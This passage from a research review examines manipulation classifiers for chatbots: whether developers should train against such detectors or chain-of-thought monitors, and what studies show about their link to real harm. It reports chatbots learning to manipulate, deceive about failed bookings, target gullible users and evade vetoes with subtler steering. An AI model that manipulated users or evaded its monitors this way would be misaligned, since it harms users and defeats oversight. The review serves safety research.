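Both were writing about detectors that look inside a model. A manipulation classifier reads the reply, which Mowshowitz calls X, so his rule as stated allows developers to train on the classifier. Anyone who wants to extend the ban to manipulation classifiers has to appeal to the reason behind it, which is that developers shouldn't train on what they rely on to discover failure. That reason applies if a company relies on a text classifier to find out whether its chatbot manipulates people.

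Training chatbots against the company's classifier could make it almost useless as a test, as some invented figures show. Suppose half the chatbots the company builds manipulate their users, and the classifier passes 90% of the harmless ones and 30% of the manipulative ones. A chatbot that passes then has a 75% chance of being harmless. If the company starts training against the classifier and the manipulative chatbots merely learn milder wording, 85% of them might pass. A passing chatbot's chance of being harmless would fall to 51%, barely above the 50% chance for an untested one.

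Training might also turn some manipulative chatbots into harmless ones. In this example, it would have to raise the share of harmless chatbots from 50% to about 74% for a pass to be as strong evidence of harmlessness as it was without the training. That could happen, but the company couldn't use this classifier to check.

Byrnes accepts the rule for language models, unless researchers someday understand a model well enough to detect any bad thoughts it has. He defends an exception for a different kind of system, based on his picture of the brain, where beliefs and desires are in separate parts and are learned in different ways. Developers could use a detector to read the system's beliefs, then use the results to train its desires. Since this training wouldn't directly change the beliefs, it wouldn't push them to become harder to read.

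In February 2026 he added the caveat that if such a system happens to find a form of deception that the detector misses, it will still learn to repeat that deception. This caveat applies fully to someone training a chatbot against a text classifier, and the exception is of little use to them, because the training directly changes the text that the classifier reads.

AI companies have a softer version of the rule for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers, all else equal, avoid training this reasoning to "look nice", since monitoring it depends on its staying authentic. This argument concerns only the reasoning and gives developers no reason to stop training the replies themselves to be pleasant, as they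 routinely do.

The Frontier Model Forum also says in its brief that it expects monitoring of a model's reasoning to work best for harms that require complex reasoning and to miss harms that don't, which is a reason not to rely on such monitoring alone to catch manipulation. A long confidence trick takes planning that may show up in the reasoning, but a model needs hardly any planning to tell a customer that the whole team will be heartbroken if she cancels. The reply may therefore be the main evidence of a good deal of everyday manipulation, which makes a reliable test of replies more valuable.

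Several researchers reject a blanket ban on training against detectors. Part of their dispute with the ban's supporters concerns Goodfire, a company that makes tools for reading what goes on inside models. Critics objected to its work on using such tools in training. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends this line of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training applies pressure to some stand-in for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's behaviour but avoid it for the chain of thought. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow it for behaviour and forbid it for internals, and thinks researchers should settle the question by experiment.

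He fairly describes the opposing worry, which is that training on interpretability will fail to fix the model and will also ruin interpretability as a test set. He answers that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a good test, and that he trusts no lie detectors. Someone could say the same about manipulation classifiers. If a classifier has a kappa of 0.46 against labels that people themselves dispute, losing it as a test may not matter much, but the same weakness makes it a poor training target.

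Nanda also explains that how robust a detector needs to be depends on whether the model can do well without evading it. Training tends to find the easiest way to do well. If evading the detector is the only way, the detector has to be very good, but if there is a decent alternative, evasion only has to be harder than adopting that alternative.

In the subscription example, the honest summary earned a task reward of 0.30 and the mildly worded guilt trip earned 0.55. With a penalty weight of 0.5 and a classifier score of 0.1 for the honest summary, the classifier would have to score the guilt trip above 0.6 for the honest summary to earn the higher total reward. If the honest summary had earned a task reward of 0.50 instead, any score above 0.2 would have been enough. So training against a classifier should work best for chatbots that have little to gain from manipulation, such as homework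 helpers, and worst for chatbots rewarded for sales or for keeping subscribers, which need it most.

A commenter on Nanda's post replied that the important thing is to keep a detector held out of training. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals. If the developer trains on the internals instead and stops seeing bad behaviour, the training may only have made the internals harder to read, and there is nothing further to check. By this argument, a classifier of finished replies is one of the safer things to train on, because the developer can still examine the reasoning, the internals and the effect on users.

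*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, written by a researcher at the research group Aether in July 2026, argues that developers shouldn't rule out any measure as a training target in advance, but should make sure that measures uncorrelated with it remain available for validation. Two measures can be correlated because training against one degrades both, or because both have the same blind spots.

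Shared blind spots are a serious problem for manipulation classifiers, because so many of the datasets build on *MentalManip*. Even *ReaMent*, which uses unscripted conversations, shares search phrases and much of its labelling standard with *MentalManip*. A company could train against a classifier built on one of these two datasets, check the result with a classifier built on the other, and learn much less from the check than it thought.

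The Aether post offers some hope for detectors that read a model's internal activity. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the detector's score affects how strongly training favours a response, but training doesn't work backwards through the detector. It therefore doesn't directly teach the model to write the same text with different internal activity. If the model learns to evade the detector, it mostly does so by changing what it writes. This reassurance doesn't apply to text classifiers, because they read only what the model writes.

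Text classifiers have one advantage over monitors of reasoning. The Aether post warns that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can move a computation out of the written reasoning and into the model's internals, where no other chain-of-thought monitor will find it. Manipulation can't leave the reply in this way, because the reply is what influences the user. A good enough reader who knew the facts and the user could still recognize it, even if today's classifiers can't. This is a reason to keep some human readers in reserve alongside held-out classifiers.

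*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) takes a more tentative position. It argues for being more open to training on proxies for good behaviour, but acknowledges that this partly optimizes for better-hidden misbehaviour.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that a developer who trains on a detector should run its evaluations on the earlier version of the model and make that version as available as the new one. The post attributes much of the danger to repetition. Detector training removes the bad behaviours it catches, further capabilities training creates new ones, and after many rounds the behaviours that remain are those best hidden from the detector. A company that penalizes manipulation in every product update would run the same risk. Publishing results for the earlier version would show outsiders how manipulative the chatbot was before the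 penalty, but not whether the version customers use had improved or had only changed its wording.

### Restrict the data and the taxonomies

The case for restriction is that a labelled list of tactics could also teach people to use them. This worry is easier to find than a sustained argument for restriction. Wang and colleagues warn that *MentalManip* could help someone build a scam chatbot, yet they released their labels. The argument therefore has to be inferred from what the datasets contain and how people could use them.

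For some dialogues, the *MentalManip* labels give both the manipulator's technique and the victim's weakness it exploits. This information would be useful to a victim's counsellor but also to a manipulator choosing how to approach a victim, and nobody can withdraw the dataset from people who have already copied it.

A list of manipulative tactics written for labellers can also serve as a prompt, and research on manipulation uses taxonomies this way. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told a model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative cues from a published taxonomy. The model used such cues more than three times as often as when it had the goal without the list. The list may not account for the whole difference, because in the second case the researchers also told the model not to deceive people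 or invent misinformation.

But making a model use more recognizable tactics doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. Much of what the lists contain is also common knowledge, so restricting them would inconvenience researchers more than scammers. Wang and colleagues found their key phrases by searching the web for things manipulative people say. Kenton and colleagues described guilt-tripping, peer pressure and making people doubt their own judgement in an openly published paper about preventing these tactics.

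*MentalManip* also lacks the information that a persuader would want most. Its labels record that a character tried to shame someone, but not whether shaming worked better than an honest request would have. A dataset that paired conversations with measured changes in belief would be much more useful for training a persuasive model, so if restriction makes sense for any data, it is probably this kind. Researchers who think text labels are not enough favour the studies that produce such data.

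Withholding all the data would also be a problem for the other views, because outside researchers need labelled examples to build classifiers independent of a company's own. Without them, companies would be left to check themselves. Withholding part of the data might help, however. If an independent group kept a test set private, no developer could train against it, even by accident. Someone who thinks the lists are harmless could still support this, since the aim would be to protect the test rather than to keep tactics away from scammers.

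### Measure what happens to people

Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning it takes place between two parties. An attempt succeeds only if the person changes their view because of it. A benchmark that scores a model's text can count attempts but not show whether they worked. Tests with simulated users are also limited by how accurate the simulation is.

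The same sentence affects people differently. Janice canceled her trip to Brazil because her father told her, "Your mother and I will be sick with fear," but another daughter might have gone anyway. A classifier that reads only the father's lines would give both conversations much the same score. A company that wants to know how many customers its chatbot pushes into a bad decision therefore has to examine what its customers do.

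Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people on public policy, finance and health. They found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

Their position still leaves a role for classifiers. They distinguish process harm, which manipulation always causes because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which it causes only if it changes the person's beliefs or behaviour to their detriment. On this account, the father wronged his daughter a little even though she was unmoved. To measure process harm, the researchers used a language model as a kind of manipulation classifier, having it search replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency.

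They also have a practical reason to keep looking at the text. Before a release, a developer can reliably observe what a model does, but not what will happen to its users. If cues strongly predicted harmful effects, counting the cues would give developers an early test that takes little effort.

The law sometimes requires evidence of outcomes as well. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A high classifier score doesn't establish that. They used a lower standard in their own study, partly because researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on participants. They measured outcomes such as whether people would give up part of a small bonus. These measures provide some evidence about real decisions, but they can't substitute for evidence of harms as severe as losing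 one's savings after months of pressure.

Measuring effects alone also can't separate manipulation from good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Janice's father changed her behaviour at least as much when he got her to return the money she had embezzled as when he got her to cancel the trip. A study that recorded only what she did would count both as successful influence. Someone would still have to examine how he persuaded her, and that requires the same judgement that labellers find so hard.

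For the same reason, belief shift would make a poor training penalty. Carroll and colleagues mention heavily penalizing influence as one possible way to remove the incentive to manipulate, but a health chatbot trained this way would lose reward for convincing a patient to see a doctor. Studies of people are also too slow and expensive to score every response during training. They are better suited to checking a finished model, where they provide a test that wasn't used in training.

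### The factual questions behind the disagreement

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* treats the decision to train on a detector as a trade-off: the training may teach a model to behave better in general, or it may favour models that hide their behaviour. The post is about scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims of its own, but the same trade-off applies to manipulation. How to settle it, and how much weight to give the alternatives, depends on questions that researchers can investigate:

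- **Do the labels identify influence that harms people?** If replies that classifiers flag do people no more harm than other replies, a low score says little about safety, and neither training nor testing on it protects users much. The case for studying people directly becomes much stronger.
- **When training lowers the score, does the manipulation go away?** If human readers and independent classifiers also find less of it, and users do better, Cundy and Gleave's approach has a future in this field. If only the trained-against score improves, developers should keep their classifiers for testing.
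- **Does the labelled data make models more persuasive than they already are?** Restriction is worth its cost only if the data adds something that a capable model, or a determined scammer, doesn't already have.
- **Do warnings change what people do?** A warning that arrives too late, or that people ignore, is a weak reason to publish a dataset. A warning that stops people from sending money to a scammer is a strong one.
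- **Can developers and auditors share a classifier without handing it to the people it is meant to catch?** If they can, there is less need to choose between open research and restriction. If they can't, every release has to justify itself against the harm it could do.

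## Whether the labels track influence that harms people

A developer who trains or tests a chatbot with a manipulation classifier assumes that replies with high scores harm people more than replies with low scores. Labelled film dialogues can't test this, because the listeners are fictional. A test needs labels on what a chatbot wrote and measurements of how it affected the people who read it. Benchmarks supply the labels, but few studies also measure the effects on people. Those that do find only a loose connection between the labels and the effects, though some of them test it less directly than their conclusions suggest.

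### Benchmarks that score what the chatbot writes

*DarkBench* (2025) covers manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. Akbulut and colleagues class it as a single-turn benchmark, meaning the chatbot gets one prompt and gives one reply. Its score therefore measures how a chatbot answers, but not what a user does next.

*ChatbotManip* (2025) uses whole conversations and covers eight manipulation strategies in four everyday settings. Language models wrote the conversations, and the dataset keeps 553 of them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compares such datasets and marks this one as having no check against real people's behaviour. *ChatbotManip* found that chatbots often manipulate even when their prompts look benign.

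*CogManip* goes further and tries to estimate effects, but with a simulated user. In each four-turn dialogue, the model under test plays an assistant and GPT-4o plays the person asking for help. GPT-4o also judges the dialogue, rating each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. The judge reads the private reasoning that the assistant writes before each reply, so it has evidence of intent that a classifier of replies wouldn't have.

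Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points. A total of 30 could mean that three strategies appeared at full strength or that all 15 appeared faintly. The most common strategies were flattering feedback, "tactical deception" and "strategic sandbagging". Flat denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 dialogues.

To measure impact, *CogManip* rates how well the simulated user keeps its independent judgement, from 0 (it gives in completely) to 1. This rating has a correlation of −0.89 with the total manipulation score, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation is weaker evidence that the labels track effects than its size suggests, because the same AI judge apparently supplied both numbers, and a judge that rates a dialogue as highly manipulative may also be more likely to rate the user as giving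 in. The correlation also comes from only 65 data points, each an average over 200 dialogues, and averaging removes most of the variation between dialogues.

Even in this simulation, the 15 strategies correlate differently with the user's independence. Emotional blackmail had a correlation of −0.81, obfuscation had almost none, and sandbagging was associated with slightly more independence. Adding their scores into one total treats a point of each as equally bad.

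*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used human raters to label how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Across five apps, 37.4% of replies contained emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The raters' reliability scores were all above 0.9, far better than the agreement on the film dialogues, probably because the situation is so narrow. When a user says she is leaving and the chatbot pressures her to stay, the purpose of the reply is easy to recognize. The percentages are shares of replies, so they don't show how many users stayed.

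### More cues, but not reliably more influence

Akbulut and colleagues measured both manipulative cues and people's responses in nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

Each participant first gave a position on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, for example, they said how they would split $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which also argued for one side. The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in all of these chats. In half of them, they told it to use manipulative cues, and in the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

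Participants then gave their position again. The researchers counted a belief as "strengthened" if the person already leaned towards the chatbot's side, or was neutral, and moved further that way. They counted it as "flipped" if the person crossed from the other side. Two decisions followed, one free and one that cost money:

| Domain | Free commitment | Commitment that cost money |
|---|---|---|
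| Public policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake part of a bonus on the chosen investments |
| Health | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement |

The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictional, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

In the public policy chats, the language model that searched for the eight cues found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. Both versions of Gemini had a greater effect than the cards on three of the four outcomes, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. If the cues had caused the influence, participants who talked to the instructed version should have changed their minds more often than those who talked to the other.

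The instruction to manipulate did help in finance and health. In finance it strengthened more people's beliefs, but it didn't flip more people's beliefs or get more people to invest. In health it flipped more people's beliefs. The version without the instruction did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs about health. The researchers didn't count cues in these two domains because they had validated their judge only on public policy, so it's unknown whether the cues explain the gains.

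Small effects may also have gone undetected in the public policy conversations. Each version of Gemini talked to roughly 1,100 people, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points. But the result makes it unlikely that tripling the rate of cues had a large effect.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations and found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Maligning an outside group, and making people doubt their surroundings or institutions, were associated with more change in belief. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, after the researchers found an error in how they had filtered the data. The researchers did not adjust for testing many cues at once.

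Fear may still work, because Gemini may have used it mainly when someone was already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the cue and the unchanged belief. The comparison between the two sets of instructions avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

The results depended on the reader as well as the text. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On public policy and health, they were more likely to commit to an action but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Changing someone's beliefs also doesn't necessarily harm them, since a participant whom Gemini persuaded to choose the steadier fund may have been better off.

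### Predicting how far a belief will move

Shen and colleagues tested existing detectors. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK bring an everyday question to GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Before and after a conversation of five to ten turns, participants used a slider to rate a related statement. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Some conversations had a harmful hidden incentive, some had a hidden incentive meant to benefit the user, and some had none. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o had the participant's personal profile.

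The steering worked, in that people exposed to a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief. But when GPT-4o judged the same conversations using prompts from earlier detection projects, its verdicts under most prompts barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The yes-or-no question based on *MentalManip* had a correlation of −0.02, and the best prompt, which asked for a general persuasiveness rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.14.

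Noisy labels can't easily explain a correlation this close to zero. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error around −0.02 runs from about −0.08 to 0.04. Random labelling errors weaken a correlation, but even if they had halved this one, the true correlation would be no stronger than about 0.17 in either direction.

A better explanation, though, is that the test measures something a manipulation detector shouldn't be expected to predict. Shen and colleagues measured the size of the shift in either direction, in all the conversations, including those with honest or well-meant advice. If good advice moves people as far as manipulation does, even a perfect detector's labels would have zero correlation with the size of the shift. A fairer test would compare how often flagged and unflagged conversations moved people towards the hidden aim.

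The detectors were also GPT-4o with a borrowed prompt. Prompted models agree with the *MentalManip* labels much less than fine-tuned ones do, so the result is weak evidence about a classifier trained on those labels. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods may be good at recognizing tactics and that predicting belief change is a different task.

They then asked four language models to do that task. Each model read the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o the highest. The apparent large improvement over the detectors may partly reflect the first rating, which the detectors didn't have. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up and plenty to come down, so a model can predict part of the shift from the first rating alone.

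The predictions weren't very accurate either. GPT-4o missed by 14.3 points on average, while a program that always predicted no change would have missed by 15.7, the size of the average shift. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than that program when they had no personal information, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about matched it. The correlations show that these models can partly rank people by how much they will move, but the models are poor at predicting how far any one person will move.

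Adding demographics, personality scores and values hardly helped. GPT-4o's correlation stayed at about 0.45, and only DeepSeek's rose noticeably, from 0.38 to 0.42. If people's reactions differ as much as the comparison between countries suggests, a short profile apparently doesn't capture why.

Shen and colleagues recommend that developers audit a model's effect on beliefs instead of detecting tactics. That seems reasonable for evaluating finished models. In training, however, penalizing predicted belief shift would also penalize good advice that changes beliefs, and reversing the sign of the penalty would reward persuasion.

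### A hidden aim is enough

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of a hidden aim with the effect of a list of tactics. The 233 participants considered hypothetical problems, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional difficulties such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

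All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden aim, with 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and points, plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| Outcome | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
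|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the good option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the good option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the helpful assistant's harmful switches on purchases, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the hidden aim. The gap between the two is large either way.)

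The hidden aim had a large effect, and the list added almost nothing. Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives alone are enough to sway people. They are right that GPT-4o didn't need the list, but the second assistant's instructions told it to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so it could find manipulative tactics for itself. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm a model with the same aim would do if it used no manipulative tactics.

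The list increased the shift in people's ratings towards the hidden option for purchases, but reduced it for emotional problems. It also seems to have made the purchase assistant easier to notice. A company that trained its chatbot to drop the listed tactics might therefore get something like the second assistant, which misled about as many people and aroused less suspicion.

The third assistant also rarely used the tactics people usually associate with manipulation. In emotional conversations, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in only 5.1%. In conversations about purchases, it used diversion in 23.1% of replies and urgency in 3%. The eight cues Akbulut and colleagues counted include guilt and false urgency, but not charm, pleasantness or diversion. A developer who used their count on these conversations could have missed much of the steering.

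The scenarios were invented, and nobody lost money. The researchers also decided in advance which options were harmful, judging, for example, that venting about a problem was worse than acting on it. But more than three quarters of the participants who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful, which suggests why readers might miss the influence too.

### Flagged conversations that users like

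Experiments last an hour at most and involve strangers and small stakes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for "disempowerment potential", a broader idea than manipulation, which covers conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A conversation can count even if the chatbot has no hidden aim, and the user has often asked for what the chatbot provides.

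The classification began with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each of the three kinds of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion worse, such as the user's vulnerability. Where the potential for distortion was at least moderate, Opus looked for signs that harm had followed, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. The system then grouped and summarized similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' messages.

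Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe distortion were rarer. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% in software development. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs of actions that the user regretted or disowned appeared in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chat to report that the advice turned out badly.

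The validation gives only limited assurance that the labels are accurate. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". False positives also matter more when the behaviour is this rare. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

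The most useful finding for training comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more approval than average, as did those where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average only where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret. A chatbot trained on immediate approval could therefore get more approval by confirming someone's false suspicions about her neighbours, as long as she never found out that they were false.

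These ratings are observational, and people who rate conversations aren't typical users. The share of flagged conversations in this sample also rose during 2025, and the researchers can't tell whether Claude had changed or different people were giving feedback. A company that tracks a classifier's score over time would face the same ambiguity.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model (also called a reward model) on 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies should have raised the share of disempowering ones if the preference model tended to score them higher than other replies, and reduced it if the model tended to score them lower. The share changed little.

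This is fairly good news for someone who wants to add a classifier penalty, because this task reward does little to encourage the model to evade it. Training directly on thumbs-up ratings may be closer to the subscription company's situation than to using the preference model in this test.

Sharma and colleagues noticed that the grader in this experiment sometimes gave two replies with identical advice different labels just because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The phrase may help some users by reminding them that the decision is theirs. But this weakness matters more in training than in measurement, because a model trained against the grader could learn to add such phrases to every reply, which would improve its score even if people followed the advice just as before.

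### Cues that change nobody's mind

These studies suggest that a classifier can flag a cue that has no effect on anyone and can also fail to flag a reply that steers people into harm. These two errors have different consequences for training.

The public policy experiment gives some reason to think the first error is common. If a developer penalized the cues that Gemini used there, Gemini's score would fall and it would appear less manipulative, but its influence on people's beliefs might not change.

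Removing such cues can still be worthwhile, because a failed attempt at manipulation is still a process harm, and most people would rather not have a chatbot try to make them feel guilty. But if a penalty stopped these attempts, that would not be evidence that the chatbot had become less able to influence people.

The penalty might even make the chatbot more effective if heavy-handed fear appeals put people off, which the correlations suggest but can't establish. The task reward alone would also push the model away from such appeals, since ineffective tactics aren't rewarded. The classifier would speed this up by penalizing the crudest tactics even before the model had learned that they fail.

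A classifier that treats any appeal to fear as manipulation would also penalize honest warnings. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain that waiting could kill him is appealing to fear, with good reason. To avoid penalizing that reply, the classifier would have to account for whether the danger was real.

### Steering with true statements

The second error is more serious for anyone using the score as a target. Suppose a customer tells the subscription chatbot that she can't afford to stay. It replies that she will lose her discount and that rejoining later will cost more. Both statements are true, and the tone is friendly. The company has a free plan that would meet her needs, but the chatbot doesn't mention it. She keeps paying for something she can't afford, and the chatbot has hidden its aim, so this is manipulation by the definition used here. But no sentence in the reply contains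 a cue, and a classifier that sees only the conversation can't detect that the free plan was left out.

None of the studies isolates this kind of steering, but several suggest that it could work. Akbulut and colleagues' cards presented a one-sided selection of information, without conversation or personal pressure. In the health experiments, they showed three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other. The cards moved people more in health than in the other two domains, which may partly explain why Gemini looked weak there by comparison. Because no group saw balanced information, the experiments can't show how much the selection itself contributed. Akbulut and colleagues also cite large experiments on political persuasion in which the persuasiveness of replies depended mainly on how rich in facts they were.

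Penalising a high classifier score in the reward would tend to move a chatbot towards replies that are selective but true. In an invented example, a guilt trip scores 0.9 on the classifier and keeps 20 of every 100 customers who would be better off leaving. A selective but true reply scores 0.1 and keeps 30. An honest reply that mentions the free plan also scores 0.1 and keeps 5. The penalty rules out the guilt trip, and the task reward then favours the selective reply. The average score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, while the number of customers harmed rises by half.

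More of the usual labelled dialogues wouldn't fix this, because the classifier would need to know what the chatbot left out, and the dialogue doesn't contain that. A subscription company could supply the terms of every plan and have the classifier check whether the reply mentions the plans that suit the customer. But for advice about a career or a marriage, no one has a complete list of relevant facts, and every short answer leaves most of them out.

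Another option is to tell the classifier what the chatbot is trying to achieve. Shen and colleagues had two trained annotators rate some of the study's conversations. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 on whether the chatbot was pursuing its hidden incentive, and 0.47 on the tactic used in individual turns. The 0.80 figure comes from only 17 conversations, and the annotators presumably knew which incentive to look for. Still, the difference suggests that "does this reply push the user towards the paid plan?" is an easier question than "is this reply manipulative?". The easier question also applies equally well to a reply made entirely of true statements.

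This works best when someone has written the aim down, as the researchers did in their prompts. An outside auditor may not have access to a company's instructions to its chatbot. If the chatbot learned to keep customers because its training rewarded that, there may be no written instruction, and the auditor would have to look at the reward.

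## Whether training against a classifier removes manipulation or hides it

Researchers have trained models against detectors of several kinds of bad behaviour. Some of the models behaved better afterwards, while others kept misbehaving in ways the detector missed. No published experiment seems to have used a classifier built on labels like *MentalManip*'s and then checked the effect on real people, so the evidence comes from related experiments. The closest is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which used a chatbot that talked to simulated users.

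### A chatbot that learned to please its users

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Williams and colleagues trained it further to win approval. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

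| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing, and wants support for it | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | Leave out the risks |
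| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version, also became more harmful after the same training.

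Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only a minority of users who would. These users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot learned to target gullible users without being told who they were. In another version, half the users were susceptible and could be distinguished from the rest only by their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target the ones who liked red. When the opening messages were identical too, it learned to identify susceptible users from the rest of the conversation, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

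A company that tracks an average classifier score could easily miss this. Suppose its classifier has the error rates that GPT-4 Turbo had on film dialogues, flagging 68% of manipulative conversations and 40% of innocent ones. If its chatbot went from manipulating nobody to manipulating 2% of its users, the share of conversations flagged would rise from 40% to 40.6%.

### Vetoing harmful conversations

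To keep harmful conversations out of the training data, Williams and colleagues gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, a veto. They tried it in four ways:

- GPT-4o-mini said whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, and the researchers discarded the conversation if it was.
- It answered the same question with a written set of principles to apply.
- It rated the harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
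- It answered the plain question, but the researchers used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them.

The veto ran in every round on conversations the chatbot had just produced, rather than on a fixed dataset. Each round therefore favoured replies that pleased the user and that GPT-4o-mini did not veto, much as a penalty in the reward would.

The vetoes often reduced harm, although no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers will discover a false confirmation by the time they reach the airport, but if the chatbot talks them out of the trip, they may never find out that the booking tool had failed.

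This is the clearest published case of filtering that removes one form of manipulation and produces a subtler one. GPT-4o-mini had access to the failed booking attempts. It was also told that the user couldn't see them and that hiding errors was an example of deception, so missing information doesn't explain the result. Giving a classifier the facts behind a conversation, such as the terms of every subscription plan, may therefore not be enough for it to detect steering.

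Asking the veto model a more specific question might have helped. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, also measured the results by counting the replies that nudged users away from booking. It could apparently recognize the nudge when asked about it directly, but often let it through when asked whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful. Using one model for both jobs also makes the measured reductions in harm less certain, because any harm it tends to miss could get past the veto and also go uncounted.

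The booking setting also discouraged honesty, because users tended to give the chatbot bad ratings when it admitted that the booking had failed. After the veto removed the advantage of lying, changing the subject still earned more reward than telling the truth. Developers could address this without relying on a classifier by changing the task reward, for example by not counting a low rating against the chatbot when it has correctly reported an error.

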